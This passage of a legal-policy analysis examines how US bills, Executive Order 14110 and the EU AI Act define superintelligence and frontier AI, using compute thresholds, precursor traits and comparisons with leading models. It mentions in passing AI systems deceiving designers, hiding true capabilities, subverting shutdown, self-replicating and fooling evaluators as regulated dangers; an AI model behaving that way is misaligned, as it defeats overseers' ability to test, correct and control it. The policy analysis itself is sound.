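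The Energy Secretary may propose a new definition of an advanced system by rule, perhaps one based on test results, but the rule takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. Like a bill, a joint resolution has to pass both houses and be signed by the president or survive a veto. S. 2938 provides no fast-track procedure, so a minority of senators could block the resolution with a filibuster. If Congress does nothing, the 10^26 threshold stays. This keeps the agency from suddenly lowering the threshold on developers, but it also means the Secretary can do little more than suggest a change. The Secretary's power to propose definitions doesn't extend to superintelligence.

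LegisLetter, a bill-tracking site, lists one action on S. 2938, its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. S. 2938 and S. 5493 will both expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them first.

### What changed between September 3 and September 23

Sanders and Casar described superintelligence in several ways before they released a bill. Four versions appeared within three weeks.

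| Version | Comparison with people | Test of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders on social media, September 3 | "smarter than any human" | Able to operate beyond human control |
| Press release, September 3 | "surpass human intelligence" | Able to overthrow human governments, or has dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
| Summary of the bill, September 3 | "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity |
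| Bill text, September 23, as reported | Exceeds people in most domains or tasks | Able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

The press release is *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, has the broadest of the four definitions. It includes machines that only match people, so it would have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence. "A broad range" is also much easier to meet than "most". A model that matches ordinary adults on 40 out of 100 tasks, spread over law, medicine, mathematics, translation and programming, matches them on a broad range by any normal use of the words, but not on most.

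The introduced text is narrower on both points. It covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). This definition no longer covers the model with 40 successes, or a machine that matches people at everything without exceeding them at anything. The revision left unclear which humans the machine has to beat. The model in the earlier example did better than the median adult on 80 tasks and better than the best expert on 30, so it is superintelligent if the bill means the median adult but not if it means the best expert.

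Under both the summary and the bill, a system counts as superintelligence if it meets the comparison with people or if it could disempower humanity. A system could therefore qualify even if it is worse than people at most things. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, since a program that could seize control of the world's weapons would be dangerous whatever its other abilities. The summary also counted "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as a way of disempowering humanity. "Undermining" is so broad that a system that constantly produced political lies might qualify.

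Under the disempowerment test, whether a system's abilities are "sufficient", as the summary puts it, depends partly on how well people have defended their power grids, laboratories and armies. The same program could fall under the ban one year and outside it the next if other people repaired their software. Nobody can directly test the ability to disempower people, so an evaluator would have to infer it from smaller abilities, such as breaking into computers or deceiving a supervisor.

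### The precursor ban

S. 5493 also prohibits those smaller abilities directly. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill calls any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" and names six. The bill bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, and it counts use inside the developer's own company as deployment. The list begins with the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development, and includes circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports three others: giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

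*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, a lawyer's essay from 2025, argues that a ban has to prohibit the conditions that make a catastrophe possible. Some proposals had defined AGI as any AI that could lead to human extinction. The essay objects that a rule defined by an outcome can't apply until the outcome has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. It compares the ban it favours with arms control, which uses quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that carries 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. For AI it suggests, only as illustrations, autonomous replication, the acquisition of resources at scale, and systematic deception.

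The argument is right about timing but overstates the precedent. International inspectors use the plutonium and uranium figures to plan their safeguards, and the missile figures come from an export-control arrangement. States may lawfully hold far more than 8 kilograms of plutonium under inspection. The larger difficulty is measurement. S. 5493 prohibits precursors to superintelligence, as the essay recommends, but that alone doesn't make the bill precise, because the reported traits have no units that an inspector could measure, as plutonium does.

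Deception shows how broad such a trait can be. A program that can only play poker still deceives its opponents when it bluffs. If the statutory wording is as broad as Roll Call's paraphrase, owning that program would be an offence. The drafters surely meant a machine that misleads the people responsible for it. S. 2938 is closer to that meaning because it limits "scheming behavior" to deceiving "human designers or operators", including by hiding the system's true capabilities and objectives.

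The effect of the phrase "could lead to" also depends on whether the six traits are a complete list or examples. The phrase merely explains why the traits are listed if the list is complete. If they are examples, any other characteristic that could lead to superintelligence also counts, and the ability to write good software is an obvious candidate. The reading might determine whether the ban covers a few dangerous models or most of the industry.

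Reason argues that the bill covers today's leading models in any case. It cites the sponsors' press release of September 23, which described current models as able to "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Both descriptions match traits listed in the bill. Reason also cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Reason concedes that whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the bill also covers a system that can "automate" research, without specifying a degree.

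A defence lawyer would reply that automating many steps is different from automating "the process", and that a press release doesn't settle the meaning of a statute. That reply might work for AI research, but it is much weaker for hacking, where Astra has already reached the top level of OpenAI's scale. On a plain reading, the precursor ban probably covers the leading public models, whether or not they meet the definition of superintelligence.

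That would overlap awkwardly with the rest of the bill. S. 5493 also pauses work on advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines, in Stan's account, as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause ends when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules, and companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. But if a permanent ban already covers any system with a precursor trait, and the leading models have several, the department would have few leading models left to approve. Under the September 3 summary, a company might have been able to keep its model by removing the trait, because the agency would have supervised the "removal" of dangerous capabilities, such as unauthorized cyberattacks, and the "destruction" only of superintelligence itself.

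### The two bills and the four systems

The choice between "all" and "or" affects coverage more than any other word in these definitions. The definition in S. 2938 requires all three of its traits, so it covers only one of their eight possible combinations. S. 5493 joins its two tests of superintelligence with "or", so it covers three of the four possible combinations. The ban covers any system with at least one of six precursor traits, which is 63 of the 64 possible combinations.

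Doubt about whether a model has a trait helps the developer if the definition requires "all" of its traits, but hurts the developer if it joins them with "or". Suppose a court is as likely as not to find each trait in a new model, and the traits are unrelated. The chance of the court finding all of three traits is one in eight, while the chance of it finding at least one of six is 63 in 64. Real traits tend to go together, since a model that is good at hacking is probably also good at AI research, so the true difference is smaller, but the direction is the same.

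| System | Superintelligence under S. 2938 | Duties under S. 2938 | Superintelligence under S. 5493 | Precursor ban in S. 5493 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading public model | Arguable on each trait | Yes, if training took more than 10^26 operations | Depends on which people and tasks count | Very probably covered |
| Hurricane model | No | Only above 10^26 | No | No |
| Small copy of a large model | Depends on what it can do | None below 10^26 | Depends on what it can do | Covered if one trait survives the copying |
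| 1,200 cooperating agents | Possibly, as a group | Depends on the models underneath | Depends on what counts as a system | Covered through the models underneath |

The September revisions matter for the leading model. A prosecutor would have an easy case under "match or exceed" and "a broad range", but under "exceed" and "most" would first have to convince a jury which tasks count toward the total.

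Both bills leave out the hurricane model because it is not general. But S. 5493 does cover some other narrow systems, because its precursor ban doesn't require generality. A program that only designs proteins, for example, could be banned because it might help someone design a biological weapon. Covering such systems seems intentional and defensible, but it makes "superintelligence" the wrong name for what the bill prohibits.

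Under S. 2938, the maker of the small copy would have no duty to the Energy Department, even if the copy had every trait of superintelligence, because distillation takes far less than 10^26 operations. The copy may fall outside the pause in S. 5493 for the same reason, but that bill's permanent prohibitions have no minimum size. They also cover possession, so they could apply to a hobbyist who had downloaded the copy onto a laptop.

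These bills can cover the group of agents more easily than definitions that refer to "a" system. S. 2938 defines superintelligence as a kind of "artificial intelligence", an uncountable noun, so the grammar doesn't exclude a group. The precursor ban also makes it less important whether the group counts as one system, because a model that can hack or deceive has the relevant trait before anyone runs 1,200 copies of it. The question would still matter if the dangerous ability appeared only in the group.

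The modification clause in both S. 2938 and the September 3 summary covers a system that "can easily be modified" to show the relevant abilities. Without it, a developer could avoid the definition by switching off an ability that is easy to switch back on. In the earlier example, half of the model's 80 successes needed tools that nobody had connected yet, and the clause would let an evaluator count them if connecting the tools is easy. How easy a modification is depends on who makes it and when. The developer has the weights and can retrain the model in an afternoon, while a customer can only change the instructions. If somebody publishes a free tool that gives a model long-term memory, every model that works with the tool immediately becomes easier to modify, including models already on people's computers. That would be a reason to test again in a study programme, but under a criminal ban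 it could make a lawful product unlawful without any action by its maker.

### Proof before training

Before training begins, there is no model to test. Developers can forecast a model's average performance from smaller training runs, but they can't determine from that general score whether the model will meet the comparison with people or the test of disempowerment. An engineer could predict quite accurately how well a new model will guess the next word and still not know whether it will be able to deceive its supervisors.

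Prosecutors could use other evidence, such as a company's internal plans, which may show what it was trying to build, and its previous model, which may already have had some of the traits. The September 3 summary included penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban. For a criminal attempt, American courts usually require an intention to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. They don't require that the attempt could have succeeded. A prosecutor would then have to prove that the company meant to build superintelligence, but not that the finished model would have qualified.

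A definition that depends on intent would favour companies that keep quiet about their goals. A company that says it is pursuing superintelligence supplies evidence of its intent. Meta, for example, named one of its divisions Superintelligence Labs in 2025. A rival that trained an equally large model but described it as a better office assistant would be harder to convict, so companies would presumably soon stop describing superintelligence as their goal.

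Officials mostly can't determine whether a model is superintelligent until it is at least partly trained. S. 5493 seems to be written with this problem in mind, because it includes procedural duties and a computing threshold that officials could apply before training, instead of relying on prosecutors alone. Roll Call reports that firms would have to submit plans to the new department before development and get its final approval before public deployment. During the pause, officials could use the threshold of 10^25 operations, because a developer has to budget its computing before a training run begins and therefore knows roughly how many operations the run will use.

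### Would the ban be too vague to enforce?

American courts strike down a criminal law as vague if it doesn't tell people what it forbids, or if it lets the authorities decide case by case whom to punish. The phrase "guess at its meaning" comes from *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926). Oklahoma had required firms with state contracts to pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". The Supreme Court observed that employers paid a range of wages for the same work, and that nobody could say where a locality ended. The comparison in S. 5493 has the same two defects, because human performance is a range and a "domain" has no agreed boundary.

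In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people who loitered or wandered the streets to give the police "credible and reliable" identification. The law left each officer to decide what was credible, and the Court said the more important part of the vagueness doctrine was the need for minimal guidelines to prevent arbitrary enforcement. If several AI companies have models with similar abilities, a definition that arguably covers all of them would let an administration prosecute only the company it disliked. The risk is greater when the list of tasks is also a matter of choice.

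*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the decision that bears most directly on "could lead to". A federal law imposed at least 15 years in prison on certain offenders with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, and it counted as violent any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime and estimate its risk. The Court found this too uncertain, although it had no objection to laws under which a jury judges the risk of something a defendant actually did. A jury could use real facts to decide whether a model can break into a computer, but it would have to imagine how the science might develop to decide whether some unlisted characteristic "could lead to" superintelligence.

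An imprecise law can survive a vagueness challenge if it requires criminal intent. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court upheld a local rule on selling drug paraphernalia and noted that requiring knowledge can reduce vagueness. In *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979), it struck down a Pennsylvania law that threatened doctors with criminal liability if they didn't take special care of a fetus that "may be viable". The Court objected that experts could disagree about viability and that doctors who misjudged it in good faith could still be liable.

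S. 5493 lies between these cases. Reason reports that its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustified risk, so an engineer who made a careful and honest mistake would have a defence. But a person can consciously ignore a risk only if it is definite enough to recognise. An engineer may know that a model might learn to hack, but it's less clear what it would mean to know that the model might "exceed human cognitive performance in most domains" when evaluators can't agree on the domains.

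The government would also have good arguments. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Court distinguished a fact that is hard to prove from a fact that nobody can identify, and said only the second makes a law vague. It may be hard to prove that a system can help design a nerve agent, but people know what that means. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court rejected a challenge to the ban on giving "material support" to foreign terrorist groups, a crime then punishable by up to 15 years in prison, partly because the law clearly covered most of what the challengers planned to do. A laboratory with an unmistakably dangerous model might lose for the same reason. *Hoffman Estates* also allows more latitude for economic regulation because businesses can be expected to read the law and ask the regulator what it means, and the companies here are few, rich and well advised. That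 latitude is smaller when the penalty is criminal.

Part of the bill would probably survive this objection. The threshold of 10^25 operations is safe, and better drafting could make the traits about hacking and weapons safe too. The comparison with human beings is highly vulnerable as the basis of a 20-year sentence, and the open-ended phrase "could lead to" is even more so. The new department could reduce the risk by publishing a list of tests and treating any model that passed them as lawful. The real definition would then be in the department's rules instead of the statute.

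Courts often rely on a word's ordinary meaning, but that won't help much with "superintelligence". The day before the bill appeared, President Trump told the United Nations that he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake".

### The dispute over the ban

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, opposed the proposal on the day it was announced, in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). He had urged the Senate in 2023 to create an AI agency, and he accepts that a pause lasting years may be necessary, but he considers a permanent American ban on all research into superhuman AI too broad and a guarantee that the country would fall behind. He also calls the proposal "naive about the complexities in benchmarking" and thinks authoritarians could game the rules.

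The complaint about benchmarking applies to the bill text as much as to the summary, because "most" is no easier to measure than "a broad range". Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI. Aguirre would let developers continue with narrow tools and with systems "significantly below the current frontier" in software development, cyber and autonomous abilities. They could build more capable systems only after showing an independent authority "with high assurance" that they could control them. The advantage is that the state wouldn't have to prove a system is superintelligent, because the developer would have to prove it is safe. A regulator would still need to decide where the frontier is, but a mistake would lead to an unnecessary review rather than a prison sentence.

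Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

The sponsors respond to the charge that the bill would ban existing technology partly by arguing that the danger already exists. Their September 3 announcement cites the Hugging Face attack and notes that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. It also quotes Meta's promise to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if their systems outgrew the available safeguards. On this view, the bill only holds the companies to their promises. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. The sponsors justify the 20-year maximum by comparing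 it with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Some people who build these systems agree. The Associated Press report *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), published in Fortune, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, expects the current path to end in an existential catastrophe and supports a ban "for the foreseeable future".

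These replies may be good reasons to stop frontier development, but they don't answer the objection to the definition. The precursor ban covers today's models. That won't bother people who think those models are too dangerous to build, but anyone who wants to ban only machines far beyond human ability would be supporting a different law from the one the title describes. The Associated Press considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, so its wording is most likely to matter to people drafting the next bill.

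### Comparable bills

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee has included the Hawley-Blumenthal testing programme in a much larger legislative framework that also covers chatbots and child protection. According to her office's summary, the programme would have the same name, be in the same department, and collect data on incidents such as loss of control.

*The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the office of Representative Brad Sherman of California, sets aside AI "as a tool in human hands" and focuses on the possibility that it will become a "creature" with its own objectives. The stated worry is that AI could become self-aware. Self-awareness would be a worse legal test than comparison with human beings, because scientists have no accepted way to detect it in a machine. The test could also miss dangerous programs, since a program with no inner life might still pursue a harmful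 objective very effectively. Investigators can at least look for such an objective in the program's behaviour.

Legislators elsewhere have mostly avoided the word "superintelligence". Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, was about "high-impact systems". In Britain, a private member's bill that Lord Holmes of Richmond reintroduced in the House of Lords in March 2025 would create an AI authority. It defines AI but not superintelligence. California's and New York's laws on the most advanced AI use the term "frontier" models.

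In an interview released on November 11, 2026, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Schuett had recommended in 2019 that lawmakers define that capability instead of AGI. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493. According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

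## Highly capable systems: lists of abilities and comparison with existing models

A law can identify powerful AI without defining what humans can do. It can list particular abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and cover every model that has them, or it can cover models that are among the most capable in existence. Within a week of each other in autumn 2023, the White House used a list of abilities and the British government used a comparison with existing models. The European Union then wrote the comparison into binding law.

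### The list in Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, defines a "dual-use foundation model" ("dual-use" usually describes technology with both civilian and military applications). Under the order, such a model must have at least tens of billions of parameters and be usable in a wide range of contexts. It must also be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of its training data. The last criterion is that it "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, the national economy, public health or safety.

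The order gives three examples of such tasks. The first is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for non-experts. The second is enabling "powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many kinds of target. The third is escaping human control through "deception or obfuscation".

A regulator applying the order's wording about weapons would need two groups of novices, one with the model and one without it, and a harmless laboratory procedure to use in place of weapons work. Suppose 5 out of 100 novices complete the procedure using ordinary internet searches, and 10 out of 100 complete it with the model's help. The model has doubled the success rate, but 90 of the novices using it still fail, and the order doesn't specify whether that is "substantial". The result also depends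 on what the group without the model may use. If its members can consult last year's AI models, the list of abilities becomes a comparison with existing models, even though its wording hasn't changed. Perhaps 9 of them would then succeed, and the new model would hardly lower the barrier.

Hacking is easier to test, because an evaluator can set up real software in isolation and see whether the model breaks in. Somebody still has to decide how many targets are enough. Evading control is the hardest of the three to test, since a model that deceives people well may also deceive the evaluator. Although catching the model lying is good evidence of the ability, finding no lies is only weak evidence that the ability is missing.

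The order also counts models as dual-use "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards". An evaluator therefore has to test a version without its trained refusals, which customers never see and only the developer can readily supply. Refusals only hide abilities the model already has, but the order's modification clause also covers abilities the model would gain from an easy change. S. 2938 later repeated that clause almost word for word.

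### Dangers missing from the list

The order introduced the three dangers with the words "such as by", so the dangers are only examples. In principle, the order also covered a model that could bring down the payment system without hacking, because that would threaten the national economy. A closed list would have been clearer, but it would have left out the ability to automate AI research, one of the precursor traits in S. 5493, until somebody amended the order. With an open list, a developer can't know in advance everything to test for. That was tolerable here because the order only required companies to report. An open list in a criminal law would face the same vagueness objection as "could lead to" in S. 5493.

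The reporting duties partly covered dangers missing from the list. Companies developing these models, or showing an intent to do so, had to tell the government about their training plans, the security of their weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until official testing guidance appeared, those results had to include any tests of self-replication, which isn't among the definition's three dangers. A company whose model met the definition because of its hacking skill might therefore also have reported that the model could copy itself.

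Because the order also covered planned training, it set interim computing thresholds. Until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training used mainly biological sequence data such as DNA. The lower threshold covered models that the definition excludes, such as those trained only on DNA, which have neither broad training data nor a wide range of uses. This was probably deliberate, because the requirement of generality would otherwise have exempted some of the models most relevant to biological weapons.

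The size requirement had no such exception for other subjects. Under the order's definition, a model with eight billion parameters could not qualify even if it met all three descriptions of danger. NTIA, the telecommunications agency in the Commerce Department, noted that AI researchers use "foundation model" more broadly, without requiring tens of billions of parameters, and that not every foundation model has dual-use abilities.

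President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. His own Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, in effect lists only one kind of ability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies must judge whether a model is a "covered frontier model" by its cyber capabilities, and the order doesn't define the term. Under the official text in the Federal Register (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model qualifies, using a classified benchmarking process. A model that could guide a novice through making nerve gas but was poor at hacking would fall outside the category. This exclusion has little legal effect because the review of covered models is voluntary, but the government would have no claim under this order to see that model early.

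### The comparison at Bletchley and in the EU Act

While preparing for its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the British government defined frontier AI as "highly capable" general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of tasks and are at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed to on November 1, 2023, used the same comparison and also included narrow systems whose abilities could cause comparable harm.

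Neither document makes clear whether the comparison moves with time. If the comparison is with the leading models of November 2023, the standard is fixed at roughly the level of GPT-4, which many cheap models now pass. If it is with the leading models at the time of reading, only a few models can pass at any one time. Governments could leave this open because the documents were not binding.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties based on a similar comparison. It first defines a "general-purpose AI model", which must be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". This definition developed from the drafts that Calderonio mistook for definitions of AGI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a precise list of the necessary tasks is not feasible. The Commission instead uses a rough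 indicator, which is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and can generate language, or images or video from text.

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech meets the indicator but is not general-purpose, because it does only one thing well. A versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still qualify as general-purpose. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission follows the guidelines when it enforces the Act.

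Some general-purpose models also have "systemic risk". Their providers, the companies that put them on the EU market under their own names, must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". *Recital 111*, an explanatory paragraph of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, contains the same comparison.

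A strict reading of that definition would cover only the best model in the world and any that tie with it. The Commission reads it more broadly, to cover models "amongst" the most advanced, but gives no number. It is also unclear which capabilities count, since a model might equal the leader at hacking but be years behind in mathematics.

The Act's *Article 51*, published online by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gets around these difficulties by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, unless the provider shows otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the amount of training computation.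 The annex, as the EU adopted it in 2024, also lists the kinds of input and output, test results, autonomy and number of users. It presumes a high impact on the market if a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union, so a widely used model could be designated even if it isn't especially capable.

### How a model enters and leaves the category

A provider has to estimate how much computation a model's training will use before the main training run begins. If it expects to pass 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, so the Commission can learn of a model before it has been trained. The guidelines allow the estimate to be off by up to 30 per cent.

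The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception. It might submit actual or forecast test results to show that the model won't be among the most advanced. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the case. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a model safe. Like Biden's order, the EU classifies a model by what it could do without its safeguards.

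If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider's additional duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or its information turns out to be wrong, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

The Commission can also designate a model as presenting systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can do this even if the model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, or if the provider failed to give a required notification. The provider of a model designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider can ask again six months later.

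The guidelines describe no comparable review for a model that entered the category through the presumption and has since become outdated. They compare such a model with the most advanced ones "at the time of notification", which makes sense for a new model but doesn't settle what happens once better ones are released.

The Commission can also change who is covered by changing the thresholds. Article 51 requires it to amend them by delegated act, a form of secondary EU law, when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), by July 2025 France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In November 2025, when the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, the technology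 lobby CCIA complained to Euronews (2025) that the package "misses critical opportunities to raise the outdated compute threshold".

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the criteria for designation. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) also reports the postponement. By April the Commission still hadn't promised a new figure, although observers expected tens of models to pass the existing one within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

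The Omnibus became law as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The AI Act Service Desk marks the passages that the Omnibus added or amended, and Article 51 had no such marks as of July 27, 2026. The figure is still 10^25, and the Commission can still change it.

Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office depends heavily on their answers. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" means. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, similarly objects that the most demanding duties rest on what providers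 declare about themselves, and asks for the capacity to check claims about computing and test results.

This is a particular problem for a relative definition, because one company's results help set the standard for its rivals. If the leading company tests its best model but doesn't publish the scores, the "recorded" standard is lower than the real one, and more of its competitors' models count as advanced. If it publishes inflated scores, a rival can more easily argue that its own model falls below the standard.

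### Three generations of models

Suppose evaluators test models on 100 hacking tasks, and a regulator counts a model as one of the most advanced if it scores within ten points of the best. The Act sets no such margin, but any workable version of the comparison needs something like it. Model A leads the first generation with 60 tasks completed, Model B leads the second with 75, and Model C leads the third with 90.

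| Generation | Best score | Score needed | Model A (60) | Model B (75) | Model C (90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 50 | Covered | Not yet built | Not yet built |
| Second | 75 | 65 | Not covered | Covered | Not yet built |
| Third | 90 | 80 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Model A can break into the same systems in the third generation as in the first, but it has dropped out of the category because other companies built better models. If a fourth company releases Model D in the third generation with a score of 78, Model D is never covered, even though it is better at hacking than any model that existed a generation earlier.

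If Model D took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the Act requires its provider to notify the Commission, but the provider can then argue, correctly, that the model isn't among the most advanced. Model A's provider notified the Commission when its model was the best in the world, and the guidelines offer it no obvious way to reopen the question. Model A's provider could therefore keep its duties while Model D's provider has none, even though Model D is better at hacking.

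The Commission can designate a model whose capabilities are *equivalent* to high-impact ones, but this may not help, because that standard also rises as the most advanced models improve. The Act also allows designation for impact, so the Commission would have a better case if Model D had a great many users. A dangerous model with few users and middling scores is therefore the hardest to bring under the rules.

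If a law instead used a capability list and covered every model that completes at least 55 of the 100 tasks, all four models would be covered and would stay covered. The drawback is that a few generations later, a free model on a phone would also complete 55 tasks, and the regulator would have hundreds of providers to supervise.

No score in the table counts as "AGI" or "superintelligence" either. The Act covers the leading model because it leads, and would have covered the leading model of 2019 for the same reason, though that model could barely stay on one subject for a page. If a future model exceeded people at every intellectual task, the Act would put it in the same category as Model A. If three companies had such models and a fourth had a slightly worse one, the fourth company's model might fall outside the category despite exceeding people at nearly everything. A legislature therefore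 can't use a relative definition to make special rules begin when machines reach a certain level of ability.

### The case for a moving standard

Defenders of the comparison can answer that it is meant to direct attention to the models people understand least. When a company releases the most capable model so far, nobody has much experience with it. By the time two better generations have appeared, researchers have spent years finding out what Model A can do, and software companies have repaired many of the flaws it could exploit. Model A may therefore do less harm, even though its score hasn't changed. Recital 111 supports part of this argument by stating that people can better understand a model's capabilities "after its placing on the market".

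The comparison also stays current without new legislation. It limits the number of companies that a new office with few staff must supervise, and those companies can probably afford to comply.

This is a good answer for dangers nobody has discovered yet, but it is much weaker for known ones. If tests show that Model A can help a novice make a pathogen, that is just as strong a reason to keep controls on it after Model B arrives. Repairs also spread unevenly, since a software company can send out a fix overnight but there is no equivalent for people's vulnerability to a new virus.

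A legislature could use the comparison to decide which new models to examine, and a list to decide which ones must stay regulated afterwards. The EU already does part of this. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, published in July 2025, lists four risks that providers of the most advanced models should assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three closely resemble the list in Biden's order. But under the code, the list is used only to examine models already selected under the Act, so it doesn't keep an older model in the category.

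### The four test systems

| System | Executive Order 14110, before its revocation | Systemic-risk category in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Leading public model | Very probably covered | Covered |
| Hurricane model | Not covered | Not covered |
| Small copy of a large model | Not covered below tens of billions of parameters | Depends on its ability, its reach and perhaps who made it |
| 1,200 cooperating agents | Covered through the models underneath | Covered through the models underneath, with doubt about unreleased ones |

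A relative definition is easy to apply to the leading public models. The EU's definition requires only that a model be among the most advanced on the market, as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are. An evaluator can apply it without settling the argument between Huang and Walsh about whether AGI has arrived. Under Biden's order, an evaluator would have needed evidence of danger, but OpenAI provided some when it placed the original GPT-6 Astra at the top level of its own cybersecurity scale.

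Both texts exclude the hurricane model because it isn't general, and the European Commission gives a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP as an example of a model that is out of scope. The same requirement would exclude a program that only designed dangerous proteins. In the EU, such a program couldn't have systemic risk in the legal sense, however dangerous it was. Biden's order covered some of these programs through its lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data, and the Bletchley Declaration explicitly included them.

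The small copy is much harder for these definitions to cover. The definition in Biden's order would have excluded a copy with eight billion parameters because of its size, even if it had the large model's hacking ability. The EU sets no minimum number of parameters for systemic risk, but the copy would probably stay below 10^25 FLOP. Under the guidelines, a provider needn't count the computing used to train the "parent" model in distillation. It must count the computing used to generate private training data, including discarded answers, but that is normally far less.

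Who makes the copy may matter too. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to separate one model from the next. A small copy of Astra made by OpenAI might therefore count as Astra, while a copy made by anyone else would be a new model. Its provider could point out that it is less capable than the original and so not among the most advanced.

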